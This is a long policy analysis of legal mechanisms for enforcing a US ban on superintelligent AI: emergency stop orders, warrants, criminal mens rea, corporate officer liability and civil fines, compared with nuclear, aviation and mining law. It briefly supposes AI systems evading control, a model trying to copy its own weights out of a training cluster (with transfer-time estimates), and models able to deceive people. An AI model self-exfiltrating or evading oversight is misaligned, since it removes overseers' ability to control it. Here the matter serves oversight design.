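Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is the closest draft to a training stop order. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

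The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without prior notice if the danger left no time for it. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Every order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted.

| | 2024 model act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
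|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | Administrator, then president | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Finding | AI-related security risk | Covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Halts training | Yes | Not expressly | Yes |
| Seizure of weights or hardware | Yes | No | None described |
| Duration | Two months without the president, a year with | No end date | 45 days, then 90 |
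| Who must confirm it | President, then Congress | Nobody | The secretary, in writing |

*Congress moves at tech pace* objects that this bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events. Developers would have to report a theft of weights or a loss of control that had hurt nobody, but that alone would not justify a stop order. The criticism is sound for a statute meant to prevent superintelligence. If a developer trains past a compulsory pause, the agency should be able to stop it without first estimating how many people might die.

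Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills without changing that provision, companies could argue that the clause cancelled Homeland Security's power under the Kill Switch Act. A licensing statute that added its own stop order would need to specify which provision prevails.

### Nuclear plants, aircraft and mines

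Two sections of the Atomic Energy Act let the NRC take control of a plant. Under section 108, once Congress declares a war or national emergency, the commission may suspend licences, take back nuclear material and order a plant to operate, if defence requires it. Section 186 requires no declaration. In cases of "extreme importance" to national security or public health, the commission may recover the material, or enter and run the plant, before going through the usual procedures. Both sections require the government to pay just compensation for its use of a plant.

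Taking custody of a model's weights would be the AI equivalent of recovering nuclear material. Copying the power to enter and operate a facility would be much more dangerous, because a government that could take over a training run might decide to finish it. The statute should let officials run a seized model only for tests.

The NRC more often uses ordinary shutdown orders. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. No accident had occurred, and the reactors were not at fault, but the first reactor did not restart until 1989. An AI agency could likewise stop a training run because the people supervising it had become unreliable.

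The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can immediately suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate if it finds that an emergency exists. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review that finding. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. The FAA can also ground a type of aircraft by emergency order, as it did with the 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the second crash.

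The Kill Switch Act uses the same 48-hour and five-day deadlines, but the company would have to petition the secretary who had just issued the order, and if the secretary didn't answer, the petition would fail. The order would stay in force while the petition was pending. Congress should keep the deadlines but send the petition to independent technical reviewers.

Under federal mine law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected area except those needed to fix the problem, and doesn't need a cabinet secretary's approval to do so. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm before the operator can correct it. The order lasts until an inspector finds that the danger is gone, and the operator can contest it before an independent commission. Because the inspector must issue the order after finding an imminent danger,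 a mining company has less to gain by pressing for leniency.

An AI duty officer could have the same obligation if the triggers were observable events, such as model weights leaving the licensed machines or a training run continuing past a failed test. "Imminent danger" alone would be harder to apply to a model than to a mine roof, because engineers understand how roofs collapse much better than how models become dangerous.

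### What existing emergency laws can do

A president who wanted to stop a training run today would have to rely on laws written for other purposes. LawAI's legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes several of these laws as promising for particular tasks but concludes that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill defence orders before other orders, direct scarce materials and services to defence, and demand information. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the act to make developers report their largest training runs, although the Mercatus Center published an argument that the act did not authorise parts of the order. The government might slow a training run by claiming the chips it runs on for military work. But the act exists to get things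 produced, so a court would probably be sceptical of using it to stop a company from making something. The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions during a declared emergency, but the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad and the property must involve a foreign interest. The president could use it against a Chinese company renting American chips, but largely not against an American company training a model at home with its own money and staff. The act lets the president confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners involved in them.

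Export controls have come closest to working as an off switch. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until Commerce lifted the controls later that month, Roll Call reported. American users lost access only because of that practical problem. The controls stopped people from using finished models, but Anthropic could have kept training new ones.

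The president cannot fill these gaps by claiming an inherent power to seize property. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he lacked the authority because no statute allowed the seizure. Congress had considered and rejected a similar power five years earlier. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential concurrence that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. A licensing statute should therefore state expressly that the agency may halt a domestic training run, seal the site, and take custody of weights and chips.

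### Acting first and holding the hearing later

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions for urgent threats to public safety. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is the most useful precedent because it dealt with orders to stop work. Federal law required inspectors to halt surface mining at once if it endangered the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. Mine operators complained that they lost the use of their property before they had a hearing.

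The Court upheld the law because the standards for issuing an order were specific enough and operators could get a prompt hearing afterwards. An operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and the order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine. The Court held that occasional mistakes by inspectors did not make the procedure unconstitutional.

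The FRONTIER Act would fit this precedent fairly well, since it offers an expedited hearing at which the secretary has to justify the order. The Kill Switch Act fits less well because its orders have no end date and the text describes no hearing for a company that wants an order lifted. The right to go to court under the Act may make up for some of this.

Courts would probably be less willing to allow a permanent loss of property, because the government can hold a hearing once the machines are off. An emergency order should never by itself transfer ownership of chips or weights. If the government wants to keep them because someone used them to break the law, it should have to ask a court for permanent forfeiture. If it wants an innocent company's chips for its own use, it must pay for them.

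### When inspectors need a warrant

A company can halt a training run after a telephone call, but sealing a server room or checking that the chips are idle usually means entering private property. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business turned away a federal workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, but said an inspector can get a warrant without evidence of a crime by showing that the inspection follows reasonable standards, such as a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to visit.

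Three years later, in *Donovan v. Dewey*, the Court allowed mine inspections without a warrant. Mining had a long history of regulation and serious accidents, and owners knew from the mine safety law how often inspectors would come and what rules they would enforce. If an owner refused entry, the inspectors could not break in, and the government had to seek a court order.

An AI statute could include the same features to justify unannounced inspections of licensed data centres. That justification might fail, because the Court observed in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that it had put only four industries in this category: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Congress should therefore allow warrants as an alternative and keep a judge on call. Federal judges have been able to approve search warrants by telephone since 1977, so getting one need not take long. Officers can also enter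 without a warrant if waiting would risk imminent harm or the destruction of evidence, but the agency shouldn't rely on that exception for routine checks.

A company training in secret has no licence and has not agreed to inspections, so investigators would normally need an ordinary search warrant, based on evidence such as chip sales records or unexplained power use.

### A stop order from detection to release

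Suppose a developer called Larkspur is training a licensed model on 30,000 rented chips. The statute lets a duty officer issue a 72-hour stop order, which the agency's head can extend to 30 days.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 2.10 a.m. | Monitoring software detects the training machines sending encrypted data to an unknown address and cuts the outside connection |
| 2.25 a.m. | Larkspur's night engineer telephones the agency but suspects a faulty backup program and wants to continue the run |
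| 2.50 a.m. | The duty officer orders Larkspur to halt and the cloud provider to keep the connection closed |
| 2.51 a.m. | Larkspur stops the job, and the cloud provider confirms that the chips are idle |
| 10 a.m. | Inspectors seal the weights, copy the logs and leave the chips in place |
| Tuesday | Larkspur asks the independent reviewers to lift the order |
| Wednesday | The agency's head extends the order with a written finding |
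| Sunday | The reviewers rule on whether an emergency exists |
| By day 30 | The agency proves its case at a full hearing, or the order expires |

The timeline assumes that Larkspur has a central system that can stop a job within 35 seconds of a halt order and is willing to use it. The agency could make such a system a condition of the licence and test it before training starts. Stopping a model's output and stopping the chips from updating weights may take different commands, so the test should cover both. A fast halt doesn't speed up detection, which took nearly two weeks in the Hugging Face attack.

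The automatic cut-off at 2.10 matters more than the order. Sending the two-terabyte file of weights over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes, so the whole file could be gone before the duty officer acted at 2.50. Only about 2% of it could be sent in 35 seconds. The agency should make automatic disconnection a condition of every training licence and use stop orders to keep a run from resuming.

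Existing reporting deadlines are far too long for an emergency halt. The Kill Switch Act allows 15 days to report an incident. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows 72 hours in most cases, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A licensed developer should have to call the agency within the hour, even if it isn't yet sure what happened.

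If the logs show a faulty backup program, the agency should lift the order at once. A week-long halt would cost Larkspur about $10 million in computing. If the model was trying to copy itself but is not in the prohibited class, Larkspur could apply to restart from an earlier copy of the weights with better containment. If the model is in the prohibited class, the weights stay sealed while the government asks a court for forfeiture, with a separate procedure for deciding whether to destroy them. The cloud provider did nothing wrong, so it should get its chips back once examiners have wiped them.

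### False alarms

Most stop orders might turn out to be mistakes, even if the agency is careful. Suppose there are 40 licensed runs a year, and each has a 1% chance of a real emergency. If officials catch 90% of the emergencies and mistakenly halt 5% of the safe runs, they would issue about two mistaken orders a year and one justified order roughly every three years, so about 85% of orders would be mistaken.

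Whether a mistaken halt is acceptable depends mainly on how long it lasts. Halting 30,000 chips by mistake costs $4.3 million over 72 hours and about $130 million over 90 days. The duty officer can therefore issue a short order on fairly weak evidence, but a longer order should require stronger evidence. The government could also pay for the idle time when reviewers find that an order had no reasonable basis, though paying for every honest mistake would make officials hesitate in an emergency.

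Shutting down a released model harms customers as well as the developer. A hospital, for example, might lose a system it uses to schedule operations. The Kill Switch Act sensibly requires the secretary's rules to account for the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and to consider options such as slowing a system down or moving users to an earlier version. The agency should need stronger evidence to shut down a service that millions of people use than to pause a training run.

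### Abuse

An administration could use a stop order to punish a company it disliked. The Center for American Progress describes the controls on Anthropic's models as an implicit threat to other developers, and links them to the company's earlier contract dispute with the Defense Department. Commerce had a security reason for the controls, so the episode doesn't prove retaliation, but it shows why companies would worry about stop orders, especially if the president could fire the official who signs them.

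Time limits offer only partial protection, because an administration may be able to renew an order indefinitely. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of a fresh finding is better than automatic renewal, but the same secretary would make both findings. Congress could require new evidence for a second order and the independent reviewers' consent for a third. After the third order, the agency would have to revoke the licence or let the company resume.

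An order should also name the system, state the evidence and be signed by the technical official who assessed it. The agency could send the full version to Congress within a day and publish a redacted one within a month. These requirements would not stop a president willing to falsify evidence, but more people would have to take part in the lie, and some might refuse.

An industry-wide moratorium needs tighter limits, because it would stop companies that no one suspects of wrongdoing. It could still be justified if, for example, a researcher published a cheap method for turning ordinary frontier models into superintelligences, since stopping one laboratory would then achieve little. The statute might let the president halt all training runs above a stated size for two weeks and require a vote of Congress for any extension. The year allowed by the model act is too long for one person to impose,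 even in an emergency.

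## Criminal penalties and the liability of company officers

If a company loses its license for ignoring a stop order, the people who decided to ignore it can still find other jobs. Criminal penalties would let the government punish them personally. The statute has to specify which acts are crimes, who can commit them, and what a prosecutor must prove about the defendant's state of mind (mens rea).

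### The offences

A ban on superintelligence needs about six offences. Existing laws and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act give some guide to the sentences.

| Offence | State of mind to prove | Possible defendants | Closest existing or proposed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building or possessing a prohibited system | Knowledge or recklessness about what the system can do | Executives who approved the run, research leaders | 20 years (ban bill) |
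| Training without a licence | Knowledge of the run's size and of the missing licence | Executives, project leaders, a cloud provider that knew | 10 years (running a reactor without a licence) |
| Defying a stop order | Knowledge of the order | Anyone able to stop the machines | 10 years (obstructing the recovery of nuclear material) |
| Lying to the agency | Knowledge that the statement is false | Whoever wrote or approved it | 5 years (false statements to the government) |
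| Attempt | Intent, plus a substantial step towards the crime | As for the crime attempted | 20 years (ban bill) |
| Conspiracy | Agreement to commit the crime | Anyone who joined, including suppliers | 5 years (general conspiracy law) |

Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, so the statute needs its own false-statement offence only if Congress wants a longer sentence. Federal law has no general offence of attempt, so the statute has to include one for attempts to be punishable. Attempt also requires intent. A jury could convict a company's leaders of it if they were trying to build a superintelligence and had started the training run, but not if they were getting close to one by mistake.

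Defying a stop order is the easiest of these crimes to prove, because the agency knows when it telephoned and the logs record when the chips stopped. The offence should apply even if reviewers later decide that there was no emergency, since otherwise a company confident of winning the review would risk ignoring the order. It should cover only people with the power to obey, so that a technician without access to the controls isn't guilty.

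Chip suppliers would mostly worry about conspiracy charges. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court cleared merchants whose sugar, yeast and cans had ended up with illegal distillers, because selling these goods did not by itself make them part of the distillers' conspiracy. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, the Court upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that had kept selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than his practice could use. A dealer that sells chips to a licensed developer is much like the sugar merchants, while one that ships 30,000 chips to an unlicensed company and splits the order to hide its size is more like the wholesaler.

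The law on atomic weapons covers anyone who knowingly participates in developing one, including scientists as well as their managers. An AI statute with the same wording would give researchers a strong reason to refuse to work on a prohibited system. But a prosecutor would struggle to show that someone who cleaned data for one part of a training run knew what the finished model could do.

### The 20-year sentence and nuclear weapons law

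Sanders and Casar propose prison sentences of up to 20 years for individuals, including for attempts to circumvent the pause or the prohibitions. Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) says that maximum applies "in some cases", so some breaches may carry a lower one. According to Reason, the penalties cover both reckless and intentional violations.

In their summary, the sponsors call the prison term "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Federal law has several such penalties, and they differ widely.

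| Law | Conduct | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 U.S.C. 2272(b) | Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowing | "not less than 25 years or to imprisonment for life" |
| 42 U.S.C. 2272(a) | Making, possessing or using a reactor without a licence | Wilful | "not more than ten years", or up to life with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
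| 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Helping a weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power | Wilful participation or knowing support | "not more than 20 years" |
| 18 U.S.C. 832(c) | Developing or possessing a radiological weapon | Not stated | "any term of years or for life" |

The 20-year maximum sentence in Sanders and Casar's ban bill matches only the penalty for helping a foreign terrorist power. Developing an atomic weapon in the United States carries a minimum of 25 years, so Sanders and Casar could fairly call their bill lenient by comparison.

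The ban bill is also harsher in that it punishes recklessness, while the laws on atomic weapons and unlicensed reactors punish only people who knew what they were doing. Hardly anyone could build an atomic bomb through carelessness, but a developer could build a prohibited AI system by misjudging a training run. The comparison with nuclear weapons therefore supports a long sentence for someone who deliberately builds a superintelligence, but gives much less support for the same sentence when a developer took a risk and was wrong.

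Congress could grade prison sentences as the Atomic Energy Act does. Training an AI model without a license might carry a maximum of ten years, and knowingly building a superintelligence a maximum of 20 years or more, with the longest terms for people who intended to use it against the United States.

Chilson reads the 2024 model act as making it a crime to transfer a covered chip without the required form. This offence would be easy to prove, and investigating it might expose a secret data centre before training began. A fine would be enough for a first missing form, but people who hide large shipments should face prison.

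A Tennessee bill of December 2025, as introduced, would have created a Class A felony for "knowingly training" an AI system to encourage suicide or homicide, or to develop an emotional relationship with a person, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB1493* (2025). Class A felonies in Tennessee carry 15 to 60 years in prison. Legislators later replaced the text with a requirement that a state commission study AI and report by the end of January 2027, according to LegiList's *SB 1493* (2025). The original bill's test of knowledge was workable because a company knows whether it is training a chatbot to be someone's companion. The same test would be harder to apply to superintelligence, because a company may not know whether a general training run will produce one.

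### What a prosecutor must prove about knowledge

American criminal law commonly distinguishes four states of mind. People act with purpose if they want a result, and with knowledge if they are practically certain of it. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. Under strict liability, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove any of these.

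When a criminal statute doesn't specify a mental element, courts usually presume that Congress meant to require some guilty knowledge. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), Harold Staples owned a rifle that could fire automatically, but he said that it had never done so for him and that he didn't know it could. The law against unregistered machine guns did not mention knowledge. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove Staples knew about the features that made his rifle a machine gun, partly because he faced up to ten years in prison. If Congress wrote a superintelligence ban with a 20-year sentence and no stated mental element, a court would very probably require proof that the developer knew what its model could do.

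*Rehaif v. United States* (2019) applied similar reasoning to a person's legal status. Hamid Rehaif entered the country on a student visa and lost his right to stay after his university dismissed him. He then fired guns at a shooting range, although federal law bars people who are in the country unlawfully from possessing guns. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his status was unlawful. A research manager charged with unlicensed training could likewise argue that nobody had told them the company's licence had lapsed.

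In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), two doctors sentenced to more than 20 years in prison argued that they had believed their opioid prescriptions were legitimate. The statute made it a crime to knowingly or intentionally distribute such drugs "except as authorized". The Court ruled that once a defendant produces evidence of authorisation, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the act was unauthorised. Even an unreasonable belief can be a defence if it is sincere, though a jury is less likely to accept that an absurd belief was sincere.

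Like the drug law in *Ruan*, a licensing offence prohibits an act only when it is done without permission. Under a "knowingly" standard, an executive would not be guilty if they sincerely thought that a licence for 10^26 operations also covered another 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The agency could prevent most of these disputes by stating the total number of operations in the licence, including any later training, and requiring a named officer to sign for it.

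Requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge is workable for unlicensed training, because a company's own plans show how large the run is. It works badly for the ban on superintelligence, because developers can only forecast what a model will be able to do. Once a test showed that a system was prohibited, a prosecutor could charge the company for keeping or using it, but not for the decision to create it.

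A knowledge standard also rewards companies that test as little as possible. The doctrine of willful blindness reduces this problem. Under the test that the Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, people count as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. But the doctrine would not apply to an executive who put the odds at only one in five.

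### Recklessness and strict liability

Recklessness suits the ban better because it concerns risk. An executive who believes that a training run has a 20% chance of producing a prohibited system, and goes ahead without precautions, has consciously disregarded a substantial risk. The required chance falls as the possible harm grows, so even 2% could be substantial if the system might kill millions of people.

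Under this standard, a prosecutor could call almost any executive reckless after a disaster, because every frontier training run may carry some such risk. The ban on precursor systems makes this problem worse, since an engineer who merely suspected that a model could deceive people might be reckless for continuing to work on it. Moving those systems to the licensed class would help, and Congress could also provide that a developer who obeyed its license and reported every warning was not reckless.

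Supporters of strict liability could cite *United States v. Freed* (1971), in which the Supreme Court let the government prosecute people for possessing unregistered hand grenades without proving that they knew the grenades were unregistered. The Court thought that anyone holding a grenade should expect the law to regulate it. But the defendants in *Freed* knew that they had grenades, while a developer may not know that its model is a superintelligence.

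Strict liability would give companies the strongest reason to be careful, and prosecutors would not have to prove what executives believed. But it would also punish a company that followed every rule and ran every test but was unlucky. Courts have been uneasy about combining strict liability with long prison sentences, and the reasoning in *Staples* suggests that they would try to avoid applying it unless Congress was explicit. It is therefore better suited to fines or very short sentences.

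### Executives who did not take part

In a large company, the people who run a project may hide problems from executives, or executives may avoid asking about them. The responsible corporate officer doctrine lets courts convict a manager who had the power to prevent certain violations, even if the manager took no part in them and didn't know about them. The doctrine developed mainly under federal food and drug law.

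In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, the president of a drug wholesaler that had shipped mislabelled and substandard medicines. The jury had not convicted the company. His sentence was a fine and 60 days' probation.

*United States v. Park* (1975) involved a much bigger business, Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. The FDA wrote to the company's president, John Park, about the problem, and he relied on subordinates to fix it. He was convicted and fined $250. The Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. An officer can defend against such a charge by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

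Officers convicted under the doctrine have sometimes gone to prison. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter ran an Iowa egg company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010 that sickened an estimated 56,000 people. They pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, and the government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. A federal appeals court upheld their three-month sentences in 2016 by two votes to one. Four executives of the medical device company Synthes, which had tested a bone cement on patients without permission, received prison sentences of five to nine months.

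Sentences have stayed short for two main reasons. A first violation of the food and drug law without intent to defraud is a misdemeanour that carries at most one year in prison. Judges have also accepted convictions without proof of guilty knowledge largely because the penalties were light. When prosecutors can prove knowledge, sentences are far longer. Stewart Parnell, a peanut company executive who shipped products he knew might contain salmonella, got 28 years in 2015 for fraud, conspiracy and food safety crimes after nine people died.

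An AI statute could use the doctrine for a misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year in prison, that covers officers who had authority over a run that breached its licence. Even a few months in prison might matter a good deal to a wealthy chief executive. Using the doctrine to impose the ban bill's 20-year sentence would invite a constitutional challenge, and it would punish an executive whose staff had lied to them as severely as one who had set out to build a superintelligence.

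### Making executives sign

Congress could instead make senior officers find out what their staff know. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 906 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify that each periodic financial report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million.

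The law has not made convictions easy. The first chief executive prosecuted under the provision was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified against him. Scrushy said that they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Even with a signed statement, prosecutors have to prove that the executive knew it was false.

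An AI certificate should therefore focus on facts. Before each stage of a training run, the chief executive and the head of research could certify that they have read the latest test results and every written safety warning from staff, and that the agency has copies. If a warning is missing from the agency's files, email records will often show whether the officers received it. The officers could also certify that they don't expect the next stage to produce a prohibited system, but this is an opinion, so a prosecutor would have to prove that they didn't hold it.

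An executive can avoid liability under an ordinary ban on false statements by never speaking to the agency. The certificate requirement prevents this, because training can't continue until someone senior has signed. Companies might assign the signing to a junior officer with little influence, so the statute should specify which officers must sign.

### A run approved after a warning memo

Suppose Larkspur, the developer in the earlier examples, has a licence for a run of 10^26 operations. Halfway through, a researcher sends the chief executive a memo, estimating a 30% chance that the rest of the run will produce a prohibited system and recommending a two-week pause for more tests, which would cost about $20 million. The chief executive reads the memo, thinks the real chance is about 5%, and approves the rest of the run without the tests. The licence requires Larkspur to forward such memos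 to the agency, but the chief executive tells staff to keep this one internal, and then certifies that the agency has every warning.

| Standard or offence | If the model turns out to be prohibited | If the model turns out to be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Building it with intent | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Building it with knowledge | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| Building it recklessly | Probably guilty | Not guilty |
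| Building it, under strict liability | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Responsible corporate officer | Guilty of a misdemeanour | Guilty of a misdemeanour, for the breach of licence |
| Knowingly breaching the licence | Guilty | Guilty |
| False certification | Guilty | Guilty |

The chief executive didn't want a superintelligence and wasn't practically certain of producing one, so intent and knowledge are both hard to prove. Willful blindness would not help the prosecutor much, because even the memo's estimate of the risk was well below "highly probable". If the estimate had been 95%, and the chief executive had believed it and cancelled the tests to avoid a clear answer, a jury could treat that as knowledge.

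Under recklessness, the jury would first have to decide whether the chief executive really believed the 5% figure. Even that belief might not be a defence, because a 5% chance of creating something that nobody can control is arguably substantial, and saving $20 million is a poor justification for taking it. A good defence lawyer would call experts to testify, perhaps correctly, that the researcher's estimate was guesswork.

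Liability under the first four standards depends on how the model turns out, even though the chief executive made the same decision in both cases. The last three offences apply whatever the outcome, and the jury doesn't have to decide what counts as a superintelligence, since the prosecutor needs only the licence, the memo and the signed certificate. Most enforcement would probably rely on these offences, leaving the crime of building a superintelligence for the rare developer who does it deliberately or with obvious disregard for the danger.

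The researcher who wrote the memo committed no crime by warning the company. Engineers who continued the run would not be criminally liable if they didn't know about the memo, but someone who helped keep it from the agency could face a conspiracy charge.

### Certainty and severity

Research on deterrence mostly finds that the chance of getting caught matters more than the length of the sentence. The economists David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending by young people in Florida fell by only about 2% when they turned 18, even though they faced much harsher punishment from that age. But very long sentences can have some effect. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) estimated that California's three-strikes law, under which a third conviction could mean 25 years to life, reduced arrests among people with two strikes by 17% to 20%.

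One explanation is that people care less about the distant future. If someone gives each further year in prison about 9% less weight than the year before (a discount rate of 10%), a sentence of n years weighs as much as

(1 − 1.1^−n) / 0.1

years that all count fully. Ten years then count as 6.1, and 20 years as 8.5. Doubling the sentence adds only 39% to the expected punishment, while doubling the chance of conviction adds 100%.

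Evidence on companies is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared California workplaces that safety inspectors chose at random with similar ones they did not choose. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, without the threat of a long prison term. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated in 2023 that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected. A 2016 review of corporate crime research by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues found little evidence that legal penalties alone deter companies, but better results when governments combined several methods.

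A 20-year sentence might influence AI executives more than it would Florida teenagers or factory managers, because executives have lawyers, plan years ahead and have more to lose. But someone who believes that superintelligence will bring enormous wealth or power may expect never to face a court. No sentence is likely to deter that person, so the agency has to stop the training run. Spending money on inspectors, chip records and secure logs would probably strengthen the ban more than adding ten years to the maximum sentence.

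### Driving research abroad

Critics of a ban argue that it would push research underground or to less trustworthy governments, according to Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*. Prison terms might make this worse, because researchers can move more easily than data centres.

The risk that companies will move abroad comes mostly from the ban itself, since a company determined to build superintelligence would have a reason to leave even if the only penalty were losing its American licence. Criminal law can limit the movement of people, because Congress can apply an offence to Americans abroad, as it has with atomic weapons. An American engineer who built a superintelligence in another country could then face arrest on returning home. The law would have little effect on foreign researchers who never visit the United States, or on a government that refuses to extradite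 them.

Similar laws in other countries would help. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill to curb superintelligent systems and monitor their precursors. It would create new criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison. But the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law.

### Silencing staff

The more serious risk is that employees will stop putting their doubts in writing. In the Larkspur example, the memo is the prosecutor's best evidence. Lawyers at other companies would notice this and might advise researchers to raise their doubts in person or not at all. Those companies and the agency would then know less about dangerous runs.

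A safe harbour, meaning a promise not to prosecute people who report promptly, can reverse the incentive to hide violations. American pilots have had similar protection since the 1970s. A pilot who accidentally breaks a flight rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations or crimes. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns, and the programme has collected more than two million reports.

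Antitrust law offers immunity even for deliberate crimes. Since 1993 the Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation starts, or its employees who cooperate. Other people involved in the cartel can get up to ten years in prison. The economist Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that this policy raised the rate at which the government detected cartels by 62% and cut the rate at which companies formed them by 59%. Harsh penalties may therefore encourage reporting if the first to report can escape them.

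Publishing a safety plan should not be enough to earn this protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), as introduced, would shield frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could meet the publication requirement long before a dangerous run began, without telling anyone about the danger of that run.

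In a superintelligence ban, a safe harbour for self-reporting should protect only developers that stop and report at the first warning. This timing requirement is the most important condition, because without it a company could deliberately build a superintelligence and avoid penalties by reporting it afterwards. An employee should be able to qualify separately by reporting to the agency when the company won't.

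The Fifth Amendment also lets people refuse to incriminate themselves. Companies don't have this right, so the statute can require Larkspur to hand over its records. But an engineer who had broken the law could refuse to report it. The statute could overcome that refusal by barring prosecutors from using a compulsory report, or evidence derived from it, against the person who made it. Prosecutors could still use evidence from an independent source, so the agency should save the training logs before it takes the engineer's statement.

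## Civil penalties, dissolution and destruction of models

A civil penalty is a fine that doesn't require a criminal conviction. The government usually has to show only that a violation was more likely than not, so civil penalties suit breaches that don't merit prison, such as a late test report. Congress typically sets a maximum for each violation or each day. The agency or a judge then sets the amount based on how serious the breach was, whether the company has done it before and what it can afford. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, starts with what a polluter gained by breaking the law and adds an amount for the seriousness of the breach.

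Taking away the gain would be enough if the government caught every violator. Since it doesn't, a company that cares only about money will obey the law only if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that it gets caught and has to pay, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the violation. Suppose Larkspur could make $500 million by releasing a model without waiting for approval. If it has a one in four chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion. Better inspections that raised the chance to one in two would bring the figure down to $1 billion.

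### A million dollars a day

S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, would fine violators "not less than $1,000,000 per day", or at least $365 million for a year-long violation. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $365 million in less than three days. The minimum daily fine is also less than the $1.44 million a day that Larkspur pays to rent 30,000 chips. If a developer had a one in four chance of getting caught, the expected minimum fine for a year's violation would be about $91 million, while selling a leading model for a year could bring in billions.

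The U.S. Senate text sets no maximum fine, so a judge could go much higher, but it doesn't list factors for choosing the amount or specify who imposes the fine. It also uses the word "fined", which federal statutes mostly reserve for crimes, so a company could argue that the government must prove the violation beyond reasonable doubt. Congress could avoid this argument by writing "civil penalty" instead.

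### Fines based on revenue or training cost

The European Union's AI Act caps its largest penalties at 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, as Ganglani notes, and the higher figure applies to large companies. A US statute could instead base penalties on a multiple of the training run's cost. The table compares these methods for a violation that lasts 90 days.

| | Large developer | Start-up | Laboratory with no sales |
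|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 billion | $20 million | None |
| Cost of training run | $139 million | $14 million | $139 million |
| Penalty at $1 million a day | $90 million | $90 million | $90 million |
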